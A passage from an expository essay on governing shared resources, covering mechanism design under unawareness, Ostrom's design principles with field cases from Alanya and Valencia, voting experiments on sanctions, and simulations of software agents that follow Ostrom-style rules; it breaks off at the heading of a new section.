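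However, the rule gives nobody a reason to raise awareness. In an example from Pram and Schipper, an object is worth 2 to one bidder. A second bidder thinks it is worth 1 to her, but she would value it at 3 if she knew of a possibility that only the first bidder has thought of. If he keeps quiet, he wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If he tells her, she outbids him and he gains nothing. So he keeps quiet and gets the object, even though she would value it more if she knew what he knows.

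A reward for disclosure has to cover what he would lose by speaking, so paying him whatever his disclosure adds to the total value can also fail. Suppose the object is worth 3 to him, and his disclosure would raise her value from 0 to 2. He gets the object for nothing if he keeps quiet, but has to pay 2 for it if he speaks. His reward for speaking is zero because the object goes to him either way.

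### Raising awareness in rounds

Pram and Schipper have a mediator collect reports in rounds. In one of their examples, two firms bid for a complex project. The first has thought of items a and b, which would cost it 23 and 41. The second has thought of b and c, which would cost it 38 and 29. After both report, the mediator tells everyone about all three items. This combined list, the group's pooled awareness, is longer than either firm's own.

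Each firm must then elaborate its report by adding a figure for the item it had missed, without changing its earlier figures. The first firm adds 16 for c, for a total of 80, and the second adds 19 for a, for a total of 86. An agent can still mention something it held back in the first round, and the mediator then passes it on and there is another round. Once nobody changes a report, the mediator picks the option with the highest total value. If everyone is honest, this takes at most three rounds, and the third only repeats the reports from the second.

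The agents then make VCG payments based on their final reports. An agent also gets a reward for raising awareness if she alone was the first to report everything in the final pooled awareness, and the other agents split the cost equally. The reward is the most she could have gained by withholding some of that awareness, over all the combinations of types the agents might have. Nobody gets a reward if two agents tie or if, as with the two firms, no agent had the whole list before the mediator announced it.

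### What the mechanism guarantees

Pram and Schipper prove that reporting honestly and elaborating fully is a conditionally dominant strategy for every agent, and that the resulting decision is efficient given the agents' pooled awareness. This means that no available option has a higher total value once everyone considers every possibility that at least one agent had thought of. The designer need not have thought of any of these possibilities beforehand. She cannot promise particular outcomes, but she can promise to choose the option with the highest total value given what the agents reveal, and to calculate the payments by the stated rule.

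An ordinary dominant strategy, such as withholding in the public goods game, is a plan for the whole game. An agent who is unaware of some possibilities cannot make such a plan, because she does not know all the situations she might face. Each time she makes a report, a conditionally dominant strategy must do at least as well from then on as any other plan, whatever the others do, in every situation she can foresee at that point. If the mediator then tells her something new, the strategy must meet the same condition under her wider view of the game.

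This means an agent does not have to guess what the others believe, whereas Cramton and Palfrey's voters must do so before they veto anything. Pram and Schipper (2025) point out in *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* that the result therefore holds even if the agents or the mediator have mistaken beliefs about one another.

Jehiel and Moldovanu showed in 2001 that efficient mechanisms are generally impossible when agents' values depend on each other's information. That dependence can arise here because one agent's disclosure can change what an outcome is worth to another. Pram and Schipper avoid this obstacle because agents can misreport their awareness in only one direction. Ines can hide that she has thought of the waste, but she cannot describe a possibility that has never occurred to her. A large enough reward for reporting more will therefore get her to report everything.

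The guarantee does not cover possibilities that nobody has thought of, so it cannot help the lake users until at least one of them thinks of the waste.

### A hidden cost on the lake

Suppose the three are deciding whether to enlarge the boat sheds, and only Ines has now realised that waste from the sheds might kill young fish. She is about to give up fishing and rent out boats, so losing the fish would not hurt her. The values below are net of each person's share of the building costs.

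| | Ines | Ruth | Tomas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of larger sheds, ignoring the waste | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Loss from the waste | 0 | −10 | −6 | −16 |
| Value of larger sheds, counting the waste | 5 | −7 | −4 | −6 |

If Ines keeps quiet, the three members report 5, 3 and 2 and enlarge the sheds. Nobody owes a VCG payment, because any two of them would have made the same choice without the third.

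If she mentions the waste in the first round, the mediator passes it on, and Ruth and Tomas revise their reports to −7 and −4. The total is now −6, so they leave the sheds alone. Without Ruth, the total would have been 5 − 4 = 1 and they would have built, so she pays 1. Without Tomas, the total would have been 5 − 7 = −2, so he pays nothing. Ines also pays nothing.

Ines also gets a reward. Suppose the larger sheds could have been worth anything from 0 to 6 to her. Then the most she could have lost by speaking is 6, so Ruth and Tomas each pay her 3.

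| | Ines | Ruth | Tomas | Money left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines keeps quiet | 5 | −7 | −4 | 0 |
| Ines speaks, VCG payments only | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ines speaks, VCG payments and reward | 6 | −4 | −3 | 1 |

Ines would lose 5 by speaking under VCG payments alone, but with the reward she gains 1. The other two also do better than if she had kept quiet. The reward is 6 rather than the 5 she gives up, because a reward based on her own report would tempt her to exaggerate.

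Someone therefore has to know the range of what the sheds could have been worth to her. Pram and Schipper note, in a similar example, that assuming a narrower range makes the mechanism cheaper, but agents may stop being honest if the true range is wider.

### Who pays, and whether they would agree to

The calculation assumes that payoffs are quasi-linear, meaning each person's payoff is the value of the decision to her plus any money she receives. An extra coin is then worth the same to everyone. This describes Tomas poorly if he is already in debt and has to find 3 to pay Ines.

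Ruth pays the leftover 1, but it cannot simply go back to anyone in the group, because people who expect a share of such payments may change their reports. Ordinary VCG mechanisms have the same problem, and Pram and Schipper show that unawareness does not make it worse. The reward only moves money between agents, and Clarke's version never needs outside money. Pram and Schipper conclude that unforeseen events alone do not justify a project running over budget.

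But a mechanism that needs no outside money can still leave a participant with a loss. If a buyer values the two firms' project at 100, then under Clarke's version the first firm does the work at a cost of 80 and the buyer pays 80, but the firm receives none of it. For such contracts, Pram and Schipper propose a reverse second-price auction, in which the cheapest firm gets the job and the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid, here 86. The buyer also funds any reward to a firm for raising awareness. The payments then balance and no firm can lose by taking part, although the buyer might.

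Ruth and Tomas have no such protection either. They expected to gain 3 and 2 but end up losing 4 and 3. They would have lost nothing if they could have walked away after the first round and stopped the project. Pram and Schipper show that, when no option has a negative value to anyone, the Clarke version leaves no agent worse off in any outcome she could foresee at the start, but it may leave her worse off in outcomes she learns about only later. In their example, a bidder who expects to get nothing and pay nothing ends up with an object worth 2 and has to pay 3. They compare this to enlisting in an army, where recruits also commit to experiences they cannot anticipate and face severe penalties for backing out.

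People who have been through this once will be wary of it. Ruth may suspect that somebody knows something she does not and that she will have to pay to hear it, so she may vote against adopting the mechanism. Pram and Schipper acknowledge this reluctance and leave a formal treatment to later work.

The same suspicion could also weaken Ines's reason to speak. She expects the reward because, as far as she can tell, nobody knows anything she doesn't. But if Ruth separately reports a danger from submerged rocks, the pooled awareness includes both the waste and the rocks. Neither woman knew about both at the start, so neither gets a reward, and Ines has given up her larger shed for nothing. If she thought this likely, she might prefer to keep quiet. The proof does not cover this case because it tests her strategy only against situations she can foresee.

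### Irrelevant possibilities and uncertain ones

If the mechanism pays people for raising new possibilities, they may raise irrelevant ones. In the *Supplementary Appendix to "Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness"* (2025), Pram and Schipper consider an auction between two bidders who value an object at 1 and 2. The first adds to his bid that there may or may not be life on Mars, which affects neither bidder's value. The second wins and pays the usual price of 1, but she also owes the first a reward of 1.

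Their remedy is to ignore a possibility when calculating rewards if it changes neither the available options nor anyone's value for them. The winner then pays only 1. They do not want to discourage apparently irrelevant remarks altogether, because one person's remark may matter a great deal when combined with another's.

However, the modified test considers every type an agent might have, not only the type they do have. A remark can therefore still earn a reward when it matters to nobody, provided it could have mattered to somebody. Someone must also judge what could have mattered, which is easy for life on Mars but much harder for the effects of boat-shed waste on fish.

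The mechanism also assumes private values: once an agent is aware of the relevant possibilities, she knows what each outcome is worth to her, and nothing the others know would change that value. Pram and Schipper list immediate understanding among the limits of their model. In practice, Ruth would probably need to test the water before she could put her loss at 10. If Ines had already taken samples, Ruth's estimate should depend on what they contained, and Ines could mention the waste but play down how bad it was. Ines would earn the reward for raising the possibility, whether or not she was truthful about the samples.

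### Who runs the procedure

In this mechanism the agents supply all the knowledge about the decision, but the designer fixes the objective in advance, which is to maximise total value in money. The mediator collects the reports, announces the pooled awareness, works out the decision and calculates the payments. The designer must also keep her promise to carry out the efficient choice, even if she turns out to dislike it. In their earlier draft, Pram and Schipper suggest that a court could check afterwards whether she kept it, which would give the court part of the central role.

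The agents may be able to do some of the mediator's work themselves. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) summarises results on when players can reproduce a trusted mediator's result by talking only to one another. Suppose up to k players may collude and up to t others may behave unpredictably. If the players do not know each other's payoffs, talk can replace the mediator when the group has more than 3k + 3t members. Guarding against one selfish player and one unpredictable one therefore takes at least seven people, and guarding against one selfish player alone takes at least four. The lake has too few users for either. With cryptography and a reliable way to verify each message's sender, a group of more than k + t members can come very close to the mediator's result, so three people could manage it.

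These theorems apply to ordinary games, in which everyone knows the possible types and their probabilities. They do not show that talk can replace a mediator who has to pass on possibilities that others have never thought of. Even if talk could do this, someone would still have to collect the 4 that Ruth owes.

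## Human groups that write their own rules

In the early 1970s, around a hundred fishers worked the coast near Alanya, in southern Turkey, and they often fought over the best places to set their nets. Without a mediator like Pram and Schipper's to collect reports and work out payments, members of the local fishing cooperative tried different ways of sharing the sites, and after more than ten years they had a system that worked. Ostrom (1990) used this case in *Governing the Commons* to show that people who share a resource can sometimes write better rules for themselves than a government could.

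### A lottery for fishing sites

Every September, a master fisherman lists the people who want to fish and the named fishing sites. The sites are far enough apart that a net at one does not block fish from reaching the next. The fishers draw lots for their starting sites. Until January, each boat moves one site east every day. Then the fish begin to migrate the other way, and the boats move west until May.

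The fishers can run this system without knowing much about each other. Some sites are much better than others, but nobody has to say how much better, because every boat gets its turn at the good ones. Under the VCG rule, each fisher would have to report what every site was worth to him. Drawing up the list of sites did take detailed knowledge of the local waters, which the fishers had and officials lacked. Ostrom argued that the government could not have written such rules without sending staff to fish there for a long time.

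Cheats are also easy to catch. A fisher whose turn it is at one of the best sites goes out early to use it, so he will notice anyone who has taken his place. The others support him because they want their own turns respected. Nobody has to know what anyone else catches, whereas Ruth and Ines could not enforce a catch limit because they never saw what Tomas landed.

The draw also stops boats from getting in each other's way. Kaivanto (2018) analyses lotteries for fishing sites as correlated equilibria, in which a chance event assigns each player an action and nobody gains by deviating while the others comply. Suppose two fishers can each go to a good site, worth 10 to a boat that has it alone, or a poor one, worth 4. If both go to the good site, their nets tangle and they catch nothing. If both go to the poor site, each gets 2. When neither knows where the other is heading, in the equilibrium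 where both use the same strategy, each goes to the good site two days in three and averages about 3.3. If a coin toss sends one boat to each site, they average 7. The loser of the toss gets 4 and would get nothing by going to the good site, so he has no reason to deviate.

Alanya still has some central authority. The fishers deposit a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the local gendarmes, and it is not clear how the master fisherman gets his position or how much power he has. Ostrom classed the system as fragile, partly because it had no firm limit on who could join.

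### Taking turns with water

In 1435, 84 farmers from around Valencia, in Spain, met in a monastery to approve written rules for sharing water from two of the canals that draw on the River Turia. When the river is low, the water passes down a canal from farm to farm. When it reaches a farmer, he opens his gate, takes what his crops need, and closes it again. He knows his own field best and decides for himself how much to take. If he isn't ready, he has to wait for the next round. The next farmer in line is waiting for the water, so he has a good reason to check that the first one wastes none.

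Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, describe farmers in Peru who irrigate one section of land at a time. They do this to save water, but it also lets everyone see who is irrigating.

The Valencian canals have guards as well. The farmers on each canal elect an official called a syndic, who must farm there himself, and the syndics meet every week outside the cathedral as a water court.

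### Three levels of rules

Both places have rules at each of Ostrom's three levels.

| Level | What it settles | Alanya | Valencia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Everyday use of the resource | Which site each boat fishes today | When each farmer may open his gate |
| Collective-choice | Who sets the operational rules, and how | The September meeting | The syndics decide when to switch to the rules for low water |
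| Constitutional | Who may take part in setting them, and how that can change | National law on cooperatives | Owners of irrigated land elect the syndics |

Because the levels are separate, the syndics can respond to a dry month without renegotiating who is in charge. The separation also means people can have a say at one level and none at another. A farmhand who owns no land may know the ditches as well as anyone, but he can't vote for the syndic. In Alanya, the fishers wrote the operational rules, but a national legislature had already decided that cooperatives could make local arrangements.

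### Eight principles and 77 cases

Ostrom looked for specific rules that all long-lasting commons shared and found none. Some groups rotate sites, for example, while others limit equipment or close the resource for part of the year. She instead proposed eight design principles that are more general than these rules.

Cox and colleagues checked Ostrom's design principles against 91 studies published after her book. They split three of the principles in two and coded 77 cases, recording whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. They followed the judgement of each study's authors and left a blank where a study gave too little information. The table gives their counts.

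| Principle | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Users' benefits are in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the operational rules can take part in changing them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
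| 4. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4. The monitors are users or answer to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Governance has several layers, with small groups inside larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

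Every principle was more common among the successes, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but the eighth. Participation, the third principle, was present in 77% of the successes and 30% of the failures. Six communities succeeded without it, so it is not essential, and seven others failed despite having it. Successes and failures differed much more in whether monitors answered to the users.

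The counts cannot show what caused what. A thriving fishery might keep people coming to meetings, for example. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which the forests with a guard were in worse condition. The researchers concluded that villagers were hiring guards because their forests were already in trouble.

### How participation brings in local knowledge

Cox and colleagues explain the third principle by pointing out that users can easily get first-hand information about their situation, which is especially useful when conditions change. As an example of what can happen without such information, they describe how the municipality of Dhulikhel, in Nepal, banned villagers from taking anything from a forest. By custom, the villagers had collected fallen twigs for firewood and leaf litter for animal bedding. Few people obeyed the ban, and the forest came under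 heavy pressure.

If the villagers had taken part, none of them would have needed to understand the whole forest. Someone who collects leaf litter can object to a total ban without knowing how fast the trees grow. Others can object to other parts of the draft, and once the rule is in force, the group can fix the problems they all missed as people run into them. The Alanya fishers spent their ten years in roughly this way.

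Participation does not make people honest. Ruth could exaggerate her costs at a village meeting as easily as to a mediator. The second principle may help. In the irrigation communities of Taos, New Mexico, a member's land normally determines both how much water he gets and how much he must contribute to the system. If he claimed more land to get more water, he would also owe more. The farmers can see that this discourages lying without a theory of incentive compatibility.

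Participation also cannot supply a possibility that no one has thought of. However, Cox and colleagues recommend monitoring the resource separately from its users, which gives a group a chance to notice that something is wrong. If the lake users counted young fish as well as days at sea, they might see the young fish dying even while Tomas kept to the limit. They would then have a reason to look for another cause.

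### Missing failures, local elites and outsiders

Researchers tend to write about commons that last, which may bias this evidence. Ostrom did include failures, among which Acheson (2011) lists fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia. Cox and colleagues also had nearly as many failures as successes for some of the principles. But groups that quarrel and break up after one meeting are unlikely to appear in case studies.

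Researchers who know the principles might also be more inclined to find them in successful cases. There is some evidence against this, because the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them slightly more than the 60 that did (an average of 3.97 versus 3.60 on a scale from 1 to 5). Still, Cox and colleagues worked at Ostrom's university and she commented on their manuscript, so an independent review would be more convincing.

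The objection about elites is harder to answer with these data. Critics worry that a village can have an assembly on paper while a few powerful families or officials make the decisions. If the researcher who studied the village did not notice, the case counts as participation. The first principle may even help an elite, because someone has to decide who is a legitimate user. Herding groups in the African Sahel have overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as they go, so a sharp boundary could shut some of them out.

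Most of the cases also come from communities whose members depend on the resource and expect to keep dealing with each other. Several studies associate access to outside markets with less cooperation or more overfishing. On Chilika Lake, in India, newcomers began competing with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s, and the conflict led to four people being shot in 1999. Cox and colleagues think participation and several other principles would probably be useful in larger systems too, but they did not test this.

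### Fines or punishment by peers

In field studies, the effect of a rule is hard to separate from the character of the people who chose it. Experimenters can assign people to groups at random, let some groups vote on their rules, and impose rules on the other groups. They usually do this with the public goods game or a close variant.

Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *State or Nature?*, ran such an experiment with 375 students at Brown University, who played in groups of five. In each round, every member had 20 points to keep or contribute, and each point contributed gave every member 0.4 points. Each member earned 40 points if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

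The groups chose by vote between two ways of punishing members who withheld points. With informal sanctions, members saw what the others had contributed and could pay one point to take four away from any of them. With formal sanctions, the group voted on what to fine (keeping points or contributing them) and the size of the fine per point, and the computer collected the fines. A player gained 0.6 by keeping a point, so a fine of 0.8 or 1.2 was enough to make contributing worthwhile.

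Formal sanctions won 75 of 87 group votes when they were free to set up, but 27 of 96 when they cost each member 5 points a round. Choosing informal sanctions instead would have been a mistake if all players were selfish. Selfish players would never pay to punish each other, so informal sanctions would leave each of them with 20 points, while a strong enough formal fine would leave each with 35 after the fee. But many players did pay to punish. Groups that used informal sanctions in more than one phase of the game averaged 31.1 points a round in the first such phase and 36.6 in the last.

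The students also learned to design better fines. In the treatments where they voted from the start, fewer than half of the groups using formal sanctions chose the highest fine on keeping points in the first phase, but all of them did in the last two. Majority voting also protected the groups from their more hostile members. About 13% of individual votes were for fining people who contributed, but only about 2% of group decisions were.

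Everyone in this experiment could see exactly what the others had contributed, at no cost. Kamei and colleagues suggest that people might favour formal sanctions more if this information were less accurate. But the formal sanctions in the experiment also had an advantage, because the computer never missed an offender.

Six groups had informal sanctions imposed on them without a vote. They contributed over 6 points less per round, on average, than four groups that had voted for informal sanctions every time. The difference was only marginally significant, and the students who voted for informal sanctions seemed to be more cooperative to begin with, so the result does not show that voting itself made people contribute more.

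### The same rule, chosen or imposed

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, designed an experiment to solve this problem. They put 276 Brown students in groups of four, whose members played in pairs each round. If both cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both defected, each got 40. If only one defected, the defector got 60 and the other got 10. After ten rounds, the students voted on a fine that would reduce the lone defector's payoff from 60 to 48.

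With the fine, a player did better by cooperating if their partner also cooperated. But cooperating was worth the risk only if the player was about 94% sure that their partner would do the same, so the fine would work only if people trusted each other to respond to it.

Everyone voted, but the computer overrode the vote in some groups, chosen at random, and set whether they would have the fine. The students knew whether their votes had counted. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group had chosen it. The table shows how many cooperated in the next round.

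| | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the fine | 82% of 55 people | 58% of 33 people |
| Voted against the fine | 41% of 17 people | 42% of 31 people |
| Everyone | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row exaggerates the effect of choosing. In groups that chose the fine, 76% of members had voted for it, compared with 52% in groups that had it imposed, and people who voted for it were more cooperative anyway. The first row avoids this problem because it includes only people who voted for the fine, and still shows a gap of 24 percentage points. Choosing had no immediate effect on people who voted against the fine. Some of them cooperated more a few rounds later, partly because they had met partners who were cooperating.

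People may also have learned something about their group from the vote. If a fine passes, the other members probably supported it, which makes them look more trustworthy. To test this, the experimenters ran more sessions in which they told students whether at least two members had voted for the fine, even when the computer imposed it. Among supporters of the fine who knew that at least two members had voted for it, 62.5% cooperated, still well below 82%. By this estimate, information about the group explained only about a fifth of the effect.

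Outside a laboratory, nobody can override votes at random. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, developed a method that does not need the votes of people who had a rule imposed on them. In the combined data from the earlier experiment, 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents cooperated when their group had chosen the fine. Supporters made up 53% of all voters, so a typical mix would have cooperated about 61% of the time. The rate under an imposed fine was 48%, so the estimated effect of choosing the fine is 13 points, rather than the 22 that a simple comparison suggests. The method works only if people in the same group vote independently of each other, and villagers who have known each other for years probably don't.

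### When voting makes no difference

The same method found no statistically significant effect in an experiment with 216 students at the University of York. They added up numbers for either a flat payment or 25 pence per correct answer. Groups that voted for payment per correct answer got 6.8 more answers right, on average, than groups that had it imposed. Correcting for who had voted for what reduced the difference to 3.5, which was not significant. Nobody's pay depended on what anyone else did. The researchers suggest that voting may work mainly by changing what people expect from each other, which would matter a great deal on a shared lake.

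Groups that vote may also end up with different rules from the ones an experimenter would impose. In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs* (Engl, Riedl and Weber, 2017), groups of four played two public goods games side by side, with a compulsory minimum contribution in only one. When groups voted on the minimum, their contributions in the unregulated game improved over time relative to those of groups that had no minimum in either game. There was no such trend when the experimenters required full contributions from the start.

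The same trend appeared without voting when Engl and colleagues imposed on new groups the average minimum that the voters had chosen in each round. The voters had raised their minimum gradually, and this seems to have mattered more than choosing it themselves.

People can also vote badly. In the experiment with the fine, 47% of students voted against it, and those with lower mathematics scores were more likely to do so. In a review of this research, Dal Bó reports another experiment suggesting that support for efficient rules depends on how well voters understand their situation. These students could see all the payoffs, which the users of a real commons never can, and they chose between ready-made options. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether people can draft a good rule when each knows only part of the game.

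### Inheriting a rule

Most people live under rules that others chose before them. Langenbach and Tausch studied this in *Inherited Institutions* (2017), with 300 participants in Bonn who played a public goods game once in groups of three. Each player had 20 points, and the possible rule was a fine of 4 points for anyone who contributed fewer than 20. The fine was too small to deter a selfish player, who gained 10 points by keeping everything.

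In the first generation, some groups voted on the fine and a random draw decided for the others. Each second-generation group inherited the result of one first-generation group. Its members learned how that earlier group had arrived at its rule, but not how much anyone had contributed. The table shows average contributions.

| | Fine adopted by vote | Fine adopted by chance | Fine rejected by vote | Fine rejected by chance |
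|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 14.3 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Second generation | 10.9 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

In the first generation, people contributed more under a fine they had voted for and less if they had voted it down. Some of this could be selection, because cooperative people were more likely to vote for the fine and so end up with it. The second generation had no vote, so selection could not affect its results. The benefit of the fine having been voted for almost completely disappeared there, but the harm from its having been rejected remained. Langenbach and Tausch suggest that people take a rejection as a sign that others will not cooperate, and that such bad news affects them more than good news.

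The evidence for harm in the second generation comes from two sets of only 30 people, and the difference was barely statistically significant. If the result holds up, a group should be careful about voting on a useful rule that might be rejected. Langenbach and Tausch also conclude that people need to reapprove their rules from time to time to keep the benefits of having chosen them. The farmers of Valencia inherited their rules too, but they elect the syndics who apply them, while the second generation in Bonn had no say.

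## Software institutions built on Ostrom's principles

The farmers of Valencia can wait for a weekly meeting to deal with a dry month, but programs that share battery power in a wireless network may have to change their rules too often for any human operator to keep up. In 2012, Pitt and colleagues tried to give such programs their own institutions by turning Ostrom's design principles into code. Because they expected some programs to break the rules, deliberately or by accident, they aimed for institutions that would last rather than for the best possible distribution of resources at each moment.

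### Power that comes with a role

Suppose Ruth chairs the lake users' meetings. The limit becomes five days if she announces it after a vote, but not if Tomas announces it. Ruth has institutionalised power, meaning that the group accepts that certain actions by whoever holds her role change institutional facts. Institutional facts, such as the limit or the list of members, hold only because the group accepts them. An announcement cannot change a brute fact, such as the number of fish in the lake.

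Power in this sense differs from both physical ability and permission. Pitt and colleagues' institutions have ordinary members, a gatekeeper who admits and excludes them, a monitor who reports offences, and a head who runs votes, shares out the resource and punishes offenders. In one version, the gatekeeper has the power to exclude any member, but permission to do so only after that member has committed enough offences. If it excludes an innocent member, the exclusion still takes effect, although the gatekeeper has broken a rule. An outsider has no power to request a share, so its requests have no effect, but it may be physically able to take some of the resource.

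### Rules for changing rules

Artikis had earlier developed a framework in which agents can change their rules while the system runs. The programmer lists the parts of the rules that can change and the options for each. For example, the gatekeeper might have to admit anyone who meets set criteria, or might decide each case itself. Excluding a member might require a vote or only the gatekeeper's decision. These two choices give four possible versions of the institution, and members switch between them by following a higher-level procedure.

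To share out a resource, the members first vote on a voting method, then use that method to choose an allocation method, which the head applies to their requests. Since voting on a voting method already requires one, some method has to be fixed in advance. Pitt and colleagues fixed the method for the first vote and the choice of head, and wrote no constitutional rules.

There may be good reasons to keep some rules fixed. In *Sustainability*, a lecture on this research, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) discuss Peter Suber's thesis that any system with unrestricted power to change its own rules will end in paradox. They give a tiny program in which the order of the rules determines whether a claim, p, comes out true or false. The program has two ways to establish p. One requires q and t, which both start out true. The other requires r and s, but s is false, and checking r deletes t. If the computer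 tries the first way first, p comes out true. If it tries the second way first, it deletes t and finds that s is false. It then tries the first way, but t is missing, so p comes out false.

The members of these institutions also choose only from rules that a programmer has already listed. They could adopt a rotation like the one the Alanya fishers invented for their fishing sites only if it were on that list.

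### A vote in logical form

Pitt and colleagues wrote their rules in the Event Calculus, a logical language that Kowalski and Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes a system by facts that can change over time, called fluents, and by rules for how events change them. To express Ostrom's third principle, that those affected by the rules can take part in changing them, one needs a rule about who has the power to vote. In simplified notation:

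canVote(A, M) holdsAt T ← open(M) holdsAt T ∧ member(A) holdsAt T ∧ ¬voted(A, M) holdsAt T

The arrow means "if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Agent A has the power to vote on issue M at time T if the ballot on M is open, A is a member, and A has not voted on M already. Another rule turns the result into a new institutional fact:

declare(C, W, M) initiates M = W at T ← canDeclare(C, W, M) holdsAt T

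If C has the power to declare W the winner on issue M, then W becomes the rule when C declares it.

In Pitt and colleagues' example, an institution has three agents, a, b and c, with c as the head. They currently use a queue, in which the head serves members in order until the resource runs out.

| Time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c opens a ballot on the allocation method | All three members can vote |
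| 2 | a votes for rationing | a cannot vote again |
| 3 | b votes for rationing | b cannot vote again |
| 4 | c closes the ballot | Nobody can vote, and c must declare the result |
| 5 | c declares that rationing has won | Rationing replaces the queue |

A further rule obliges c to declare the option that won under the agreed voting method, but c might not comply, because agents in this framework can fail to meet their obligations.

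### The simulated institutions

To test the principles, Pitt and colleagues simulated 100 members and 20 outsiders sharing a pool of up to 10,000 units. Each member made a request in 90% of time steps, for 50 units on average, so requests from members totalled about 4,500 units a step. The pool refilled by more than this in good periods and by 3,500 or less in bad ones. A run ended when the pool was empty, when no members were left, or after 500 steps.

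Half of the outsiders took units they had no right to. In some conditions, half of the members also took up to 20% more than their allocation, and 5% took too much or too little by accident. The monitor checked only a sample of members, but it was always right about the ones it checked.

Every institution had a defined membership, which is the first principle. The researchers then added the other principles in order:

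- With the second, the head allocated the resource by a set method.
- With the third, the members voted at every step on whether to use a queue or rationing.
- With the fourth, the monitor checked members, and the gatekeeper expelled anyone it reported.
- With the fifth, offenders were only suspended at first, for 5, then 10, then 15 steps, and lost their membership at the fourth offence.
- With the sixth, an offender could appeal, and won if it had no other report against it in the last 30 steps.

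They ran each combination 100 times. The last column shows the total amount the agents took from the pool, out of a theoretical maximum of about 2,002 thousand units.

| Members' behaviour | Principles | What happened to the institutions | Units taken (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All obey | 1 | All ran out at around step 140 | 597 |
| All obey | 1–2 | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 780 |
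| All obey | 1–3 | All lasted 500 steps | 1,993 |
| Half take too much, some by accident | 1–3 | Four-fifths ran out before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 | 765 |
| Half take too much, some by accident | 1–4 | Very few ran out, but far more than 50 members were expelled | 1,000 |
| Half take too much, some by accident | 1–5 | None ran out, and many more members stayed | 1,537 |
| Half take too much, some by accident | 1–6 | Very few ran out, and membership was highest | 1,581 |

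Most institutions with four of Ostrom's principles survived by expelling well over half of their members, including many who had made honest mistakes. Suspensions kept more of them in the group and gave deliberate offenders a chance to reform.

The third row shows the value of adjusting quickly, and is weaker evidence than it seems for letting members choose their own rules. When the members had no vote, an outside decision-maker chose the allocation method by the same process they would have used, but reconsidered it only every 50 steps. The members voted at every step. They typically chose the queue when the pool was more than three-quarters full and rationing otherwise, so their votes added little to what an outsider could learn by measuring the pool. An outside controller who checked the pool at every step might have done just as well.

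### What monitoring costs

Checking one member used 50 units from the common pool, as much as a member's average request. At the high monitoring rate, the monitor checked 10% of members at each step, which used 500 units while all 100 were still in the group. At the low rate, it checked 1%, which used 50. Pitt and colleagues compared the two rates with no monitoring of members, leaving out accidents, suspensions and appeals. The figures in brackets are thousands of units taken.

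| | No monitoring | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members obey | None ran out (1,987) | Very few ran out (1,829) | All ran out before step 150 (405) |
| Half take too much | All ran out before step 160 (606) | All ran out, about 95% of them before step 175 (734) | 30% ran out (1,306) |

Heavy monitoring saved most institutions whose members cheated, but it destroyed every institution whose members were honest. Even when members cheated, monitoring directly saved little. Fifty members who each took 20% more than an average request would together take an extra 500 units a step, about as much as the monitoring used. Monitoring was still worthwhile because an expelled member also stopped receiving an allocation.

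Pitt and colleagues had found a similar problem in wireless networks, where strict security uses a lot of energy. Too much protection against battery-draining attacks also drains the batteries.

A group therefore needs some idea of how many members cheat before it can choose a monitoring rate, but it finds that out mainly by monitoring. In the simulations, the researchers set the rate and the agents could not change it. Pitt and colleagues acknowledge that an institution would need some way to learn what its members are like, and that they did not count the resources used in voting on rule changes.

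### Are the principles necessary and sufficient?

Pitt and colleagues conclude that Ostrom's principles are "necessary and sufficient" for lasting electronic institutions, but in their results the number of principles needed depended on how many members cheated. When all the members were honest, three principles were enough, and adding the fourth at the high rate made the institutions collapse. When half of them cheated, five principles prevented every collapse. Adding the sixth kept more members, but a few institutions failed. Some agents won appeals against punishments they deserved, which affected whether they reformed.

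Properly testing whether each principle is necessary would also require removing one at a time and keeping the rest. Pitt and colleagues only added them in order, so these runs don't show whether, for instance, appeals would have made up for a lack of graduated penalties.

They formalised only six of the eight principles. The seventh, that the government lets users make their own rules, held automatically because the simulation had no government. The eighth, that small groups sit inside larger ones, did not apply to a single institution. Pitt and Mertzani use the rice terraces of Bali to illustrate what a single-institution model leaves out. Neighbouring farmers who plant at different times don't all need water at once, but planting at the same time leaves their fields fallow together, which controls pests. Water temples coordinate planting among groups of villages, and yields are highest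 at that scale, between the single village and the whole river catchment.

The case for sufficiency is weaker still because the agents' responses were programmed. A suspended member could come back more obedient, and when the gatekeeper removed one outsider, the others became more cautious. If the programmer had made agents resent punishment, graduated penalties might have failed. Pitt and Diaconescu, in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, say that these systems are not models of how human societies work. In their 2024 lecture, Pitt and Mertzani make the more cautious claim that the more principles an institution had, the more likely it was to keep its members and its resource.

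### Fair shares

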